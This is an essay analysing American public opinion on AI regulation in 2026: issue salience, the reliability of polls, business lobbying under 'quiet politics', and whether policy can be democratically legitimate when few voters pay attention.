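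Daniller and colleagues reprint the results of seven Pew polls, from 1998 to 2018, in which registered American voters said in their own words what they most wanted candidates to discuss. Between 2 and 4 per cent named the environment each time. Foreign policy and terrorism rose from 3 per cent in October 1998 to 26 per cent in June 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and fell back to 6 per cent by 2018. Economic issues rose from 20 to 55 per cent in about four months of 2002. AI's current 1 or 2 per cent is therefore no guide to where it will be in a year, but the environment's record shows that an issue can also stay near the bottom for two decades.

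### Why the parties have not made AI a bigger issue

When parties take opposite sides on an issue, their supporters have a reason to learn about it and journalists have a conflict to report. The parties are not yet clearly divided on AI. In the July survey in which 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI, only 17 per cent strongly agreed with one of them, compared with 43 per cent on immigration. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. It also found that 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Kiley and colleagues found that 30 per cent approved of his overall performance in a survey that began the day AP-NORC's ended, so many respondents were probably giving their general opinion of Trump when asked about AI.

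Prominent progressives wanted to stop data-centre construction, and not all Republican politicians followed President Trump in wanting more of it. Morris (2026) recounts in *The “priorities gap” and the midterms* that in late August Trump told wary communities to "Let Data Reign" while promoting new sites on federal land. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had boasted in 2025 of his state's future as a centre for Google's AI, but he paused data-centre construction during his re-election campaign. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a ploy.

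Abbott had good reason to change his mind. Among Republican voters, 44 per cent disliked officials who backed local data centres and 14 per cent liked such officials, while 75 per cent of Democratic voters disliked them. Defending data centres gains so few votes that candidates of both parties tend to oppose them. The issue can then be prominent in a campaign but decide few votes, except among people who doubt that one of the candidates is sincere.

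Politicians' attention to the subject also grew faster than the public's. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 6 per cent of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues. By late August, Levy's *all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (2026) described how these disputes had changed the elections. Yet PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

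A sharper party split would probably make AI more salient, but it could break up existing majorities. Democrats account for much of the past year's rise in environmental concern about AI, and AP-NORC found the parties' supporters further apart on the environment and international competition than on other goals for AI policy. Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to human control. That agreement should make a law easier to pass, but it also means neither party can win many votes by raising the subject.

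## What does the public want done about AI, and how firm are those views?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and want the government to set binding rules for it. Their answers are much less consistent on what those rules should be and who should write them.

In September, 64 per cent of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders report that eight in ten called human control a highly important goal for the government, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. The Associated Press and NORC paid for the survey. NORC recruits its panel at random rather than from people who sign up to take polls.

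Quinnipiac University, which funds its own polls, interviewed 1,202 adults in the same week. The poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Given four options on pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

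Campaigners have found more support for a halt. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64 per cent of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such restrictions and paid for the poll. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults through text messages and an online panel, according to its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In September 2026 Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of voters backed a bill to pause AI development until guardrails are in place and to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, produced the poll.

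### Answers given on the spot

Some of these people may have had no opinion until a pollster asked for one. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted their answers in 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have weakened the link. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views on this question and that everyone else answered more or less at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen, another political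 scientist, later argued that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than from the respondents.

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested the idea more directly around 1980. They asked local residents whether Congress should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer gave one when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

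John Zaller offered a less bleak account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have no finished opinion on an issue, but have "considerations", or reasons for leaning one way or the other, picked up from news, conversation and experience. When an interviewer asks a question, they base their answer on the few that come to mind.

Even Ruth, the invented pharmacist, has reasons on both sides. She has seen a chatbot get dosages wrong, but it has also saved her hours of work. Suppose she has ten considerations about slowing AI down, seven in favour and three against. When asked, she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. She will support a slowdown in 98 of the 120 possible combinations, or 82 per cent of the time. Now suppose the interviewer mentions that China might pull ahead, which is one of her three reasons against. She is then certain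 to think of that reason, so she will support a slowdown only if the other two she thinks of are both in favour. Among many people like Ruth, mentioning China would cut support from 82 to 58 per cent without anyone having changed their mind.

If Converse's account fits AI, many of the answers don't reflect real opinions, whereas if Zaller's does, people have a real leaning that a single question measures only roughly. Four checks help show how firm the answers are: whether they stay the same over time, whether they change when the question is reworded, whether they change when it mentions a downside, and whether people who know more about AI give the same answers.

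### Do the answers last?

National totals on AI policy have moved little. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 79 per cent of adults wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Support for auditing programs already in use went from 77 to 78 per cent. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported on a 2023 poll in which 62 per cent of voters were concerned about the growth of AI and 21 per cent were excited. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules, put the figures at 56 and 18 per cent.

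Stable totals are weaker evidence of firm views than they seem, because random answers also produce them. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, every poll would come out near 50–50, but the split on testing was 79 to 20. Even if all 20 per cent who opposed testing were guessing, about as many guessers would have favoured it, which leaves 59 per cent who favoured it for some reason other than chance. The same calculation for Quinnipiac's question on safety standards leaves 77 per cent. These figures may be too high, since people with no opinion tend to agree with proposals that sound responsible, such as safety standards.

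Asking the same people twice is a better check of how firm their views are. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,241 members of a randomly recruited panel in February and March, and again in June and July. People's two answers about AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 would mean it didn't help predict it. Their reports of how often they had used AI in the past month correlated at 0.66, so their expectations were about as stable as their accounts of their own behaviour. Converse's correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, though he used a different statistic and his interviews were two years apart.

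The figure of 0.64 somewhat overstates how stable the public's views are. It leaves out about one panel member in eight, mostly people who were unsure at least once and so were the most likely to have no attitude. It also concerns a prediction rather than a policy, and the centre gave no such correlation for its question on regulation. The share who thought the government had done too little was 65 per cent in the first survey and 68 per cent in the second, and it rose by 3.4 points among the people interviewed both times, but either change could be due to chance.

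Answers about building data centres nearby were somewhat less stable, with a correlation of 0.55, and opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the two surveys. Random answering would not produce a shift that large in one direction. Many people evidently changed their minds, which they could do within four months even if their opinions were sincere.

### Wording and sponsors

Most people want AI to slow down and want some rules, however the question is worded. In a Fox News poll, about six in ten voters said the use of AI was moving too fast, and 71 per cent of Americans said the same of its development, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

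Support for a halt depends far more on the alternative. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents favoured the ban over no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but favoured mandatory safety standards over the ban by 66 to 21. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least would give both answers. But a campaigner could quote the first result as proof that the public wants a ban, and an industry lobbyist could quote the second as proof of the opposite. Quinnipiac's 30 per cent for stopping, in a question that also offered slowing down, falls between the two.

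Polls on preemption, which would have Congress stop states from making their own AI laws, show how a sponsor's choice of words can influence the results. *National Tracking Poll* (2025) is from TechNet, a trade association of technology companies. *Americans reject AI preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* is from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption, and its question concerned a clause in a military spending bill.

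| Poll | Choice offered | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national policy on AI development, or 50 state policies | 71 national, 29 state |
| Institute for Family Studies | Support or oppose Congress blocking states from regulating AI | 19 support, 57 oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | Bar state rules, allow them until Congress acts, or allow them indefinitely | 16 bar, 50 until Congress acts, 20 indefinitely |

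TechNet's respondents then answered about a dozen more questions, most containing arguments for national rules, before choosing again. Support for a national policy rose only to 75 per cent. The arguments therefore mattered less than the wording of the original question, which offered 50 sets of rules as the only alternative and no "don't know" option. In the same poll, 19 per cent had no opinion on whether a single national standard was important.

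Each sponsor got much the same answer twice. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) had found 76 per cent in favour of a national policy that June, and *Americans oppose the AI regulation moratorium by a 3 to 1 margin*, by Toscano and Bailey, had found a similar majority against preemption the same month. If people were answering at random, the majorities would not have been so large or so consistent. The AI Policy Institute's middle option suggests why both sponsors could find majorities. Half of voters would let states regulate until Congress does, and these voters can prefer national rules while opposing a law that blocks the states before those rules exist.

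Polls that favour regulation can be slanted too. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by a think tank generally wary of technology regulation, accused Blue Rose Research of using "leading questions and false choices" to test Democratic messages. The word "AI" also causes confusion. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* put pollsters' questions to 500 adults, then interviewed them about their answers, and found that they had different kinds of AI in mind. Someone thinking of a photo app and someone thinking of an autonomous weapon may both say they want "AI" regulated.

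### What people would give up

Quinnipiac's question on standards mentions a downside, slower development, but most Americans want slower development anyway, so for them it is another reason to support the standards. A proper test of how firm that support is would have to mention losing something people value.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Yet 69 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead of China was important, and *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes that it is unclear how they would rank that against safety. Gallup likewise found that Americans favoured both national progress in AI and rules for its safety, so many may not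 believe that they have to choose between the two.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent, a 12-point difference. If the researchers varied each proposal independently, both proposals had the same objective in roughly half the pairs, so it could not affect the choice. In the other half, people must have chosen the safety-first proposal about 62 per cent of the time. That is a clear majority, but well short of the eight or nine in ten who endorse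 safety when nothing competes with it. The United States was among the countries where the preference for safety was strongest.

The Program for Public Consultation described the drawbacks of testing in more detail. Before saying whether they supported it, respondents read that testing could raise prices, slow innovation and let federal officials build their own biases into AI. Between 59 and 69 per cent found each argument against testing convincing, with the highest share for the warning about biased officials. Between 77 and 84 per cent found each argument in favour convincing. At least four in ten respondents must have found both the first argument for testing and the first argument against it convincing, much as Zaller would expect. Even so, 79 per cent supported the tests in the end.

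People would probably find a delay to new medicines harder to accept. Of the 13 areas the Annenberg researchers asked about, medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57 per cent to 16. Pollsters would learn more about how firm people's views are by asking whether they would accept safety tests that delayed a cancer drug by a year than by asking another question about "innovation".

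### Do better-informed people agree?

The evidence suggests, though not uniformly, that majority support for regulation would not disappear as people learned more about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), support for testing rose from 75 per cent among people with no education beyond high school to 93 per cent among those with postgraduate degrees. In the summer Annenberg survey, heavy users of AI were slightly less likely to think the government had done too little, but most still thought so (63 per cent, compared with 71 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month).

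People who are educated or use AI often do not necessarily know about AI policy. Ruth would count as a heavy user, but she cannot say whether any law applies to the largest models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about the human judgements that companies use to train chatbots, points out that even sophisticated people may have no stable opinion on a question they have not considered.

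Who should regulate AI seems to be such a question. In the first Annenberg survey, only 1 per cent were unsure whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount. But 33 per cent were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, as were 28 per cent of heavy users. Part of the gap is due to the format, since people with no view could answer "about the right amount" to the first question, while the second had no equivalent option. But the format probably does not explain all of a 32-point difference among the same people.

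### How far the mandate goes

Lundgren and Tallberg read the polls as a broad instruction from the public to its representatives, and conclude that the American approach of light rules and self-regulation is out of step with what Americans want. On this reading, the instruction is specific enough to count against some actual policies. In late September, according to Claims Journal, President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would adopt voluntary safety measures in place of new federal rules. The AI Policy Institute had found in June that voters preferred required reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones by 65 per cent to 22, with majorities of both parties in favour of mandatory standards. That preference is easy to understand, since Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

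A more sceptical reading is that the answers express a mood that could change once people face an actual law. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet nearly all of them left AI out of their top two issues. People who fully believed this would surely rank AI higher. In the accompanying discussion, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas said that opinion on AI was still forming and that "nothing is stable". She added that support for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, means little until someone gives the amount.

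The tests support the first reading on aims. Majorities for caution and for binding rules have lasted for several years and under many wordings. They survive arguments about cost and appear in both parties and among the better informed, so it would be a mistake to call them non-attitudes. The sceptics are right about the choice between policies. Results there can change with the alternative on offer, and a third of people don't know which level of government should act. A senator could cite Quinnipiac's 86 per cent to support a licensing agency, compulsory outside audits or a pause until the standards are ready. These policies would affect companies and the public very differently, and the poll gives no reason to prefer one to another.

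## What happens to policy when few voters are watching?

When the same poll can be read as support for several different policies, a senator has a lot of freedom, and most voters will never check how the senator uses it. This inattention is normal. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that it is usually rational for voters to remain ignorant about policy, because learning about it takes time and a single vote almost never changes the result.

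### What one voter gains from studying AI policy

Suppose Ruth, a hypothetical pharmacist, is considering spending 20 hours before a Senate election researching which candidate has the better AI policy. Let *p* be the chance that her vote decides the election, *q* the chance that her research switches her vote from the worse candidate to the better one, and *B* the value to her of the better candidate winning. Her expected gain is *p* × *q* × *B*. In a close race, *p* might be one in a million. If *q* is one in ten and *B* is $10,000, she can expect to gain a tenth of a cent. If she values her free time at $10 an hour, the 20 hours are worth $200 to her. *B* would have to be $2 billion for her expected gain to match that.

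The result changes if Ruth cares about other people. If the better candidate's victory were worth $1,000 to each of her state's 10 million residents, their combined expected gain would be $1,000, five times the cost. Downs's argument therefore shows only that self-interest won't make people study AI policy, not that studying it is pointless. But a public-spirited voter might decide that spending the 20 hours studying health care policy would do more good.

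Companies are in a very different position from voters. If a testing rule would cost a developer $50 million, and lobbying would make the rule 10 percentage points less likely to pass, the developer can expect to gain from lobbying that costs less than $5 million. Downs likewise expected producers to have more influence than consumers, because people have the most reason to follow the policies that affect how they earn their living.

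### How quiet politics works

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied what companies do with this advantage in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He looked at the rules on hostile takeovers, which determine whether a company's managers can stop an unwelcome buyer. Few voters have ever cared about these rules.

Because of this low salience, a politician gains no votes by mastering takeover law, and a journalist gains few readers by explaining it. Managers know the subject well because their jobs depend on it, so legislators and reporters defer to them. Business lobbyists can then influence how officials understand the problem and which solution they choose. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, also stresses managers' ready access to the committees that write the rules. The result is often a voluntary code or guidelines rather than a law, so there is no parliamentary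 vote to attract attention. Culpepper attributes managers' influence to lobbying capacity and deference rather than campaign donations.

Japan is one of his cases. Hostile takeovers were rare there until the 2000s, and it was unclear what managers could legally do to prevent one. In 2004 the economy ministry set up a study group of managers, lawyers, investors and academics. While the group was working, the internet company Livedoor made front-page news with a hostile bid for control of a broadcaster. In May 2005 the government issued guidelines based on the group's work. They allowed companies, under certain conditions, to use "poison pills", which dilute a hostile buyer's stake by issuing new shares to all the other shareholders. Parliament did not vote on the guidelines. By 2008 more than 500 listed companies had adopted takeover defences.

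Executive pay affects the same managers, who have the same lobbyists and at least as much expertise, but anyone can understand a large bonus and resent it. Managers had much less control over pay rules once pay became publicly controversial. Culpepper concludes in his closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), that business power falls as salience rises. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because takeover law is also more technical than pay, and legislators might defer to experts on it even if voters were interested.

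### The permissive consensus in Europe

Governments as well as companies can benefit from inattention. In 1970 the political scientists Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold described a "permissive consensus" on European integration. Most people in the member states mildly favoured it and paid it little attention, so their leaders could negotiate with one another without worrying much about voters.

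This became much harder in the 1990s. In June 1992, 50.7 per cent of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, and three months later only 51 per cent of French voters approved it. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution in 2005. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks called this a "constraining dissensus", in which leaders had to consider how voters at home would react to anything they agreed to.

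As with European integration, the public could start paying attention to AI after governments and companies have made many of the important decisions. But Europeans mildly favoured integration while they were ignoring it, whereas most Americans already want AI to slow down. Politicians who let companies move quickly are therefore relying on voters' inattention without their approval.

### The thermostat

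Inattention would matter less if people noticed when policy had moved too far from what they wanted. The political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka compare the public to a thermostat, which turns the heat on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Their model is *R* = *P*\* − *P*, where *P*\* is how much of a policy the public wants, *P* is how much it has, and *R* is its preference for change. Wlezien's account of the "most important problem" question uses the same gap, but in the thermostat model it matters whether the gap is positive or negative.

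Suppose the public wants AI regulation with a strictness of 7 on a ten-point scale and the actual level is 3. The difference, *R*, is 4, so people tell pollsters they want more regulation. If the government raises the level to 6, *R* falls to 1 and demand for more regulation weakens, although nobody's ideal level has changed. If the government raises it to 8, *R* is −1 and people ask for less. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien found this pattern in public spending in the United States, Britain and Canada. Demand for more spending tended to fall after spending rose, and governments tended to follow demand, particularly in prominent areas such as defence and health.

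The model depends on salience because people can't react to a change they haven't noticed. If regulation rises from 3 to 6 and hardly anyone hears about it, people will keep asking for more as if it were still at 3. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of adults who thought the government had done too little about AI hardly changed between early 2026 and the summer. A politician can't tell from this whether people found recent policy inadequate or never heard of it. Politicians also have less reason to respond to *R* if it won't affect many votes. The thermostat works best on issues where the parties regularly take opposing sides, perhaps because their arguments tell people what the government is doing, and the parties have not yet divided clearly on AI.

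### How often policy matches majority opinion

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips measured how well American states follow public opinion. They combined national polls with census data to estimate each state's opinion on 39 policies, in areas such as health care, immigration and gambling, and compared this with the state's actual policy. Policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, no better than chance, though it matched more often on salient issues. States were more likely to adopt a policy the more popular it was there, but a bare majority was often not enough.

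*Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up with newer data, again found a deficit, despite some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with public opinion when the majority was large. If the same is true of AI, the very large majorities for safety standards should help, but only once legislators have a specific policy to adopt.

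Legislators' votes match majority opinion more often than policies do. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with the majority 66 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that many popular proposals never reach a vote. Voting against a popular bill leaves a record that an opponent can use, but letting it die in committee usually does not. When an issue has low salience, hardly anyone will ask what happened to the bill.

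In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that support among average citizens made almost no difference to whether a federal policy was adopted, once the preferences of affluent people and interest groups were taken into account. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each proposal, they had estimates of support among people in the middle of the income distribution (average citizens) and at the 90th percentile (the affluent), and a measure of which powerful interest groups were for or against it. In a statistical model with all three, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. With the other two held constant, a proposal had an 18 per cent chance of passing if one in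 five affluent people supported it and a 45 per cent chance if four in five did.

Affluent and middle-income citizens usually want the same policies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of the proposals studied. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the affluent had more success when they wanted change. The government adopted 37 per cent of the proposals that only they favoured, and 26 per cent of those that only the middle-income group favoured.

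Bashir (2015) added that the model explained less than a tenth of the variation in policy outcomes. He also simulated data in which average citizens had substantial influence, and the method often found almost none. Gilens replied that this result came from how Bashir had built the simulated data, including discarding about 95 per cent of them, and that the problem nearly disappeared without those steps. The counts of wins and losses do not depend on the simulation. But Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* to taking comfort from how often the middle gets what it wants, since this may happen only because the affluent want it too.

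Some of Gilens's other work dealt with this overlap by keeping only the proposals on which support in two income groups differed by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this created a Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. An invented example shows how:

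| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor (%) | Proposals adopted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20 | 30 |
| The affluent | 50 | 40 |
| The poor | 50 | 20 |
| The poor | 80 | 30 |

Within each pair of rows, the government adopts more of the proposals that poor people support more strongly. But if the four rows contain equal numbers of proposals, combining them gives an adoption rate of 30 per cent at every level of support, as if poor people's opinions had no effect.

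Half the poor support the proposals in both middle rows, yet the government adopts twice as many when more of the affluent support them. Enns found a gap of this kind in the real data. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), a published exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked whether the political conclusion had changed much. Enns replied that politicians could hardly be tracking differences in support between income groups, so something else must explain the gap. He also thinks these data cannot establish whether income groups have equal influence, or how much influence the very rich have. Two schoolteachers could together earn the 90th-percentile family income, which was about $155,000 in 2022.

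The claim that average citizens have no influence is therefore too strong, while the evidence that business groups have considerable influence has attracted less criticism. But little can be learned about quiet politics from either side's data, because pollsters mostly ask about proposals in the news and so miss many of the obscure issues on which Culpepper would expect business to do best.

### Does AI fit the account?

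Few senior congressional staff think AI is a top issue for voters. In an April 2026 survey by Punchbowl News and LSG, a public affairs firm, 6 per cent put AI and data centres among voters' top three issues, compared with 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living and 14 per cent for energy. The survey ran from 6 to 24 April, according to Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides*, so most answers came before the summer's disputes over data centres.

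These surveys are small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents, so 6 per cent is five people, and the true share could be between about 2 and 13 per cent. The difference between Democratic staff, at 7 per cent, and Republican staff, at 5 per cent, could be a single person. Still, the staff had judged voters fairly accurately, since a similarly small share of voters named AI among their own top issues in polls that spring and summer.

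Lobbying on AI has grown quickly. OpenSecrets, which compiles official lobbying disclosures, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, although Meta's total includes lobbying on other issues, such as privacy and taxes. These sums are small for such companies, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that lobbying can be worth far more to a company than it costs.

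People from the industry have also taken government jobs. In 2025 the venture capitalist David Sacks was President Trump's main adviser on AI. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was another adviser, and Michael Kratsios, a former executive at Scale AI, ran the White House science office. Their appointments show that the industry had access, but not that it changed the president's mind. He may have chosen them because they already agreed with him.

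Low salience does not always favour companies. Simstich (2025), in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, notes that specialist officials also have most power when few people are watching, and can use their expertise to resist business. To do this, they need to know about as much as the companies do. With AI, the companies have the models, the test results and many of the experts. Ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, and leading developers paid experienced researchers several times that. Congress also closed its own technology assessment office in 1995 and has not replaced it.

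Rule-making on frontier models has been largely informal, as Culpepper's account would predict. Developers write their own safety thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute test their models, but no law required them to. In September 2026, Trump announced safety measures that were also voluntary.

In AI, data centres and model testing allow a comparison similar to the one between takeovers and pay. Many of the same companies are involved in both, but data centres are much more salient. Even a governor who had courted the data centre industry paused construction during his campaign, while companies have kept most of the control over model testing. This pattern is what Culpepper would expect, though part of the difference may be that data centres need local permission and models don't.

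Culpepper's account fits less well when companies disagree. Managers facing hostile takeovers mostly wanted the same protection, whereas some AI developers have asked for binding rules that others oppose. Companies can also lose on an issue that few voters follow. Large technology companies had lobbied for a moratorium on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Few voters had heard of the moratorium, but state attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety campaigners had organised against it. Organised opposition can evidently limit business influence in some of the ways that Culpepper attributes to public attention.

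### What legislators can do out of the spotlight

Low salience can also make it easier for the parties to cooperate. In 2021 the writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias called bipartisan lawmaking that gets little public attention "Secret Congress." Once a president campaigns for a bill, the other party has a reason to defeat it. If hardly anyone has heard of the bill, a Republican can support it alongside Democrats without annoying the voters who decide Republican primaries. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have jointly proposed rules for advanced AI under similar conditions of low public attention. But low salience also makes it easy for Congress to ignore such proposals, because few voters will complain if nothing happens.

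Small groups concerned about AI safety can benefit too. A briefing from an organisation with a dozen employees may go unread when thousands of constituents are calling about a bill, but without those calls it may be the only detailed advice a legislator gets from outside the industry. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, helped sponsor California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices, with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics objected that this gave one wealthy donor's concerns too much weight in Congress.

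Safety campaigners therefore have a difficult choice. Making AI more salient should weaken the companies' advantage, but it could also turn AI safety into a party issue and drive away some of the campaigners' current allies. They would also have less control over what the public demanded. Judging by public reaction to data centres, that might be lower electricity bills rather than safer models.

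## Can a decision be legitimate if most citizens pay it no attention?

Companies and safety campaigners can both succeed when few voters are watching, but their success doesn't show that anyone had the right to decide. Democratic theorists disagree about where that right comes from, and therefore about how much attention citizens must give a decision for it to be legitimate.

An invented case makes their answers easier to compare. Independent testers score each new frontier model from 0 to 100 on how much it helps an untrained person break into computer systems. By law, a developer whose model scores above a safety threshold must add strict safeguards before release. Security researchers asked for a threshold of 40 and developers for 80. The legislature, whose members had won fair elections, set it at 60 in a public vote. One per cent of voters care about the law. Ruth, the pharmacist, is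 among the other 99 per cent. She would like AI to slow down but has never heard of the threshold.

### Legislators whom voters can remove

The simplest defence of the law is that voters chose the legislators and can get rid of them. This defence owes most to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) defined democracy as an arrangement in which people acquire the power to decide by competing for votes. Voters produce a government and can later dismiss it, but normally have no other control over it. He didn't expect more of them, because the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Unlike bridge players, voters rarely find out the consequences of their mistakes.

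Schumpeter meant this as a description of democracies, but it easily becomes a moral argument. If Ruth had a fair chance to choose the legislators and will have a chance to remove them, they are entitled to decide about thresholds on her behalf, whether or not she has a view. They might also decide more carefully than she would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry describes a version of this argument by the political theorists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick, who point out that a legislator is far more likely than a voter to cast the deciding vote. A common estimate of one voter's chance of doing so in an American presidential election is 1 in 100 million. In a chamber of 100 members, if the other 99 were each equally likely to vote either way, a member's chance would be about 8 per cent.

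But voting politicians out is a crude form of control. Ruth has one vote to cover prices, health care and AI, and she can use it only after the legislature has acted. Schumpeter himself saw this difficulty. He wrote that people eventually stop buying a bad cigarette, but they can't try out many of the most important political decisions at their leisure and without risking much. By the time voters have worked out what they think, events may have permanently changed course.

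Fear of dismissal can also influence politicians in advance. *Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) contrasts "promissory" representation, in which politicians keep the promises they made at the last election, with "anticipatory" representation, in which they do what they expect voters to approve of at the next one. An anticipatory legislator needs to guess what Ruth would think about the threshold if a gang used a new model to shut down her hospital's computers, but doesn't need to know what Ruth thinks about it today.

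This restrains legislators only if voters could connect the harm with the vote. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist Douglas Arnold argued that voters would have to notice an effect, link it to a government action, and find out what their own representative contributed. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious attack before the next election, and a 25 per cent chance that voters would trace it to the threshold. The risk of blame is then 2.5 per cent, which the senator may accept in return for the developers' goodwill.

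Mansbridge accepted that anticipatory representation fails the usual tests of accountability, and proposed judging it by the quality of deliberation instead. A politician thinking about the next election has time to change what voters will want by then, either by informing them or by misleading them. By her standard, legislators who explained in public why they chose 60 have a better claim to represent Ruth than legislators who hoped she would never find out.

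### Citizens choose the aims

The philosopher Thomas Christiano expects more of citizens, but he does not expect them to judge technical details such as cyberattack scores. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of society while legislators and experts work out the means. Everyday life gives people a good understanding of their own values and interests, but not of economics or computer security. Citizens remain in charge, as equals, as long as the specialists faithfully pursue the aims citizens have chosen.

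Equality also explains why people should obey the result. Suppose a developer ignores the law because it is sure that 80 was the right threshold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Christiano's account, the developer is claiming a greater right than everyone else to decide how people will live together.

This division of labour fits the polls on AI. Most Americans have firm views about aims but vague views about means, and Christiano would see nothing wrong with that vagueness.

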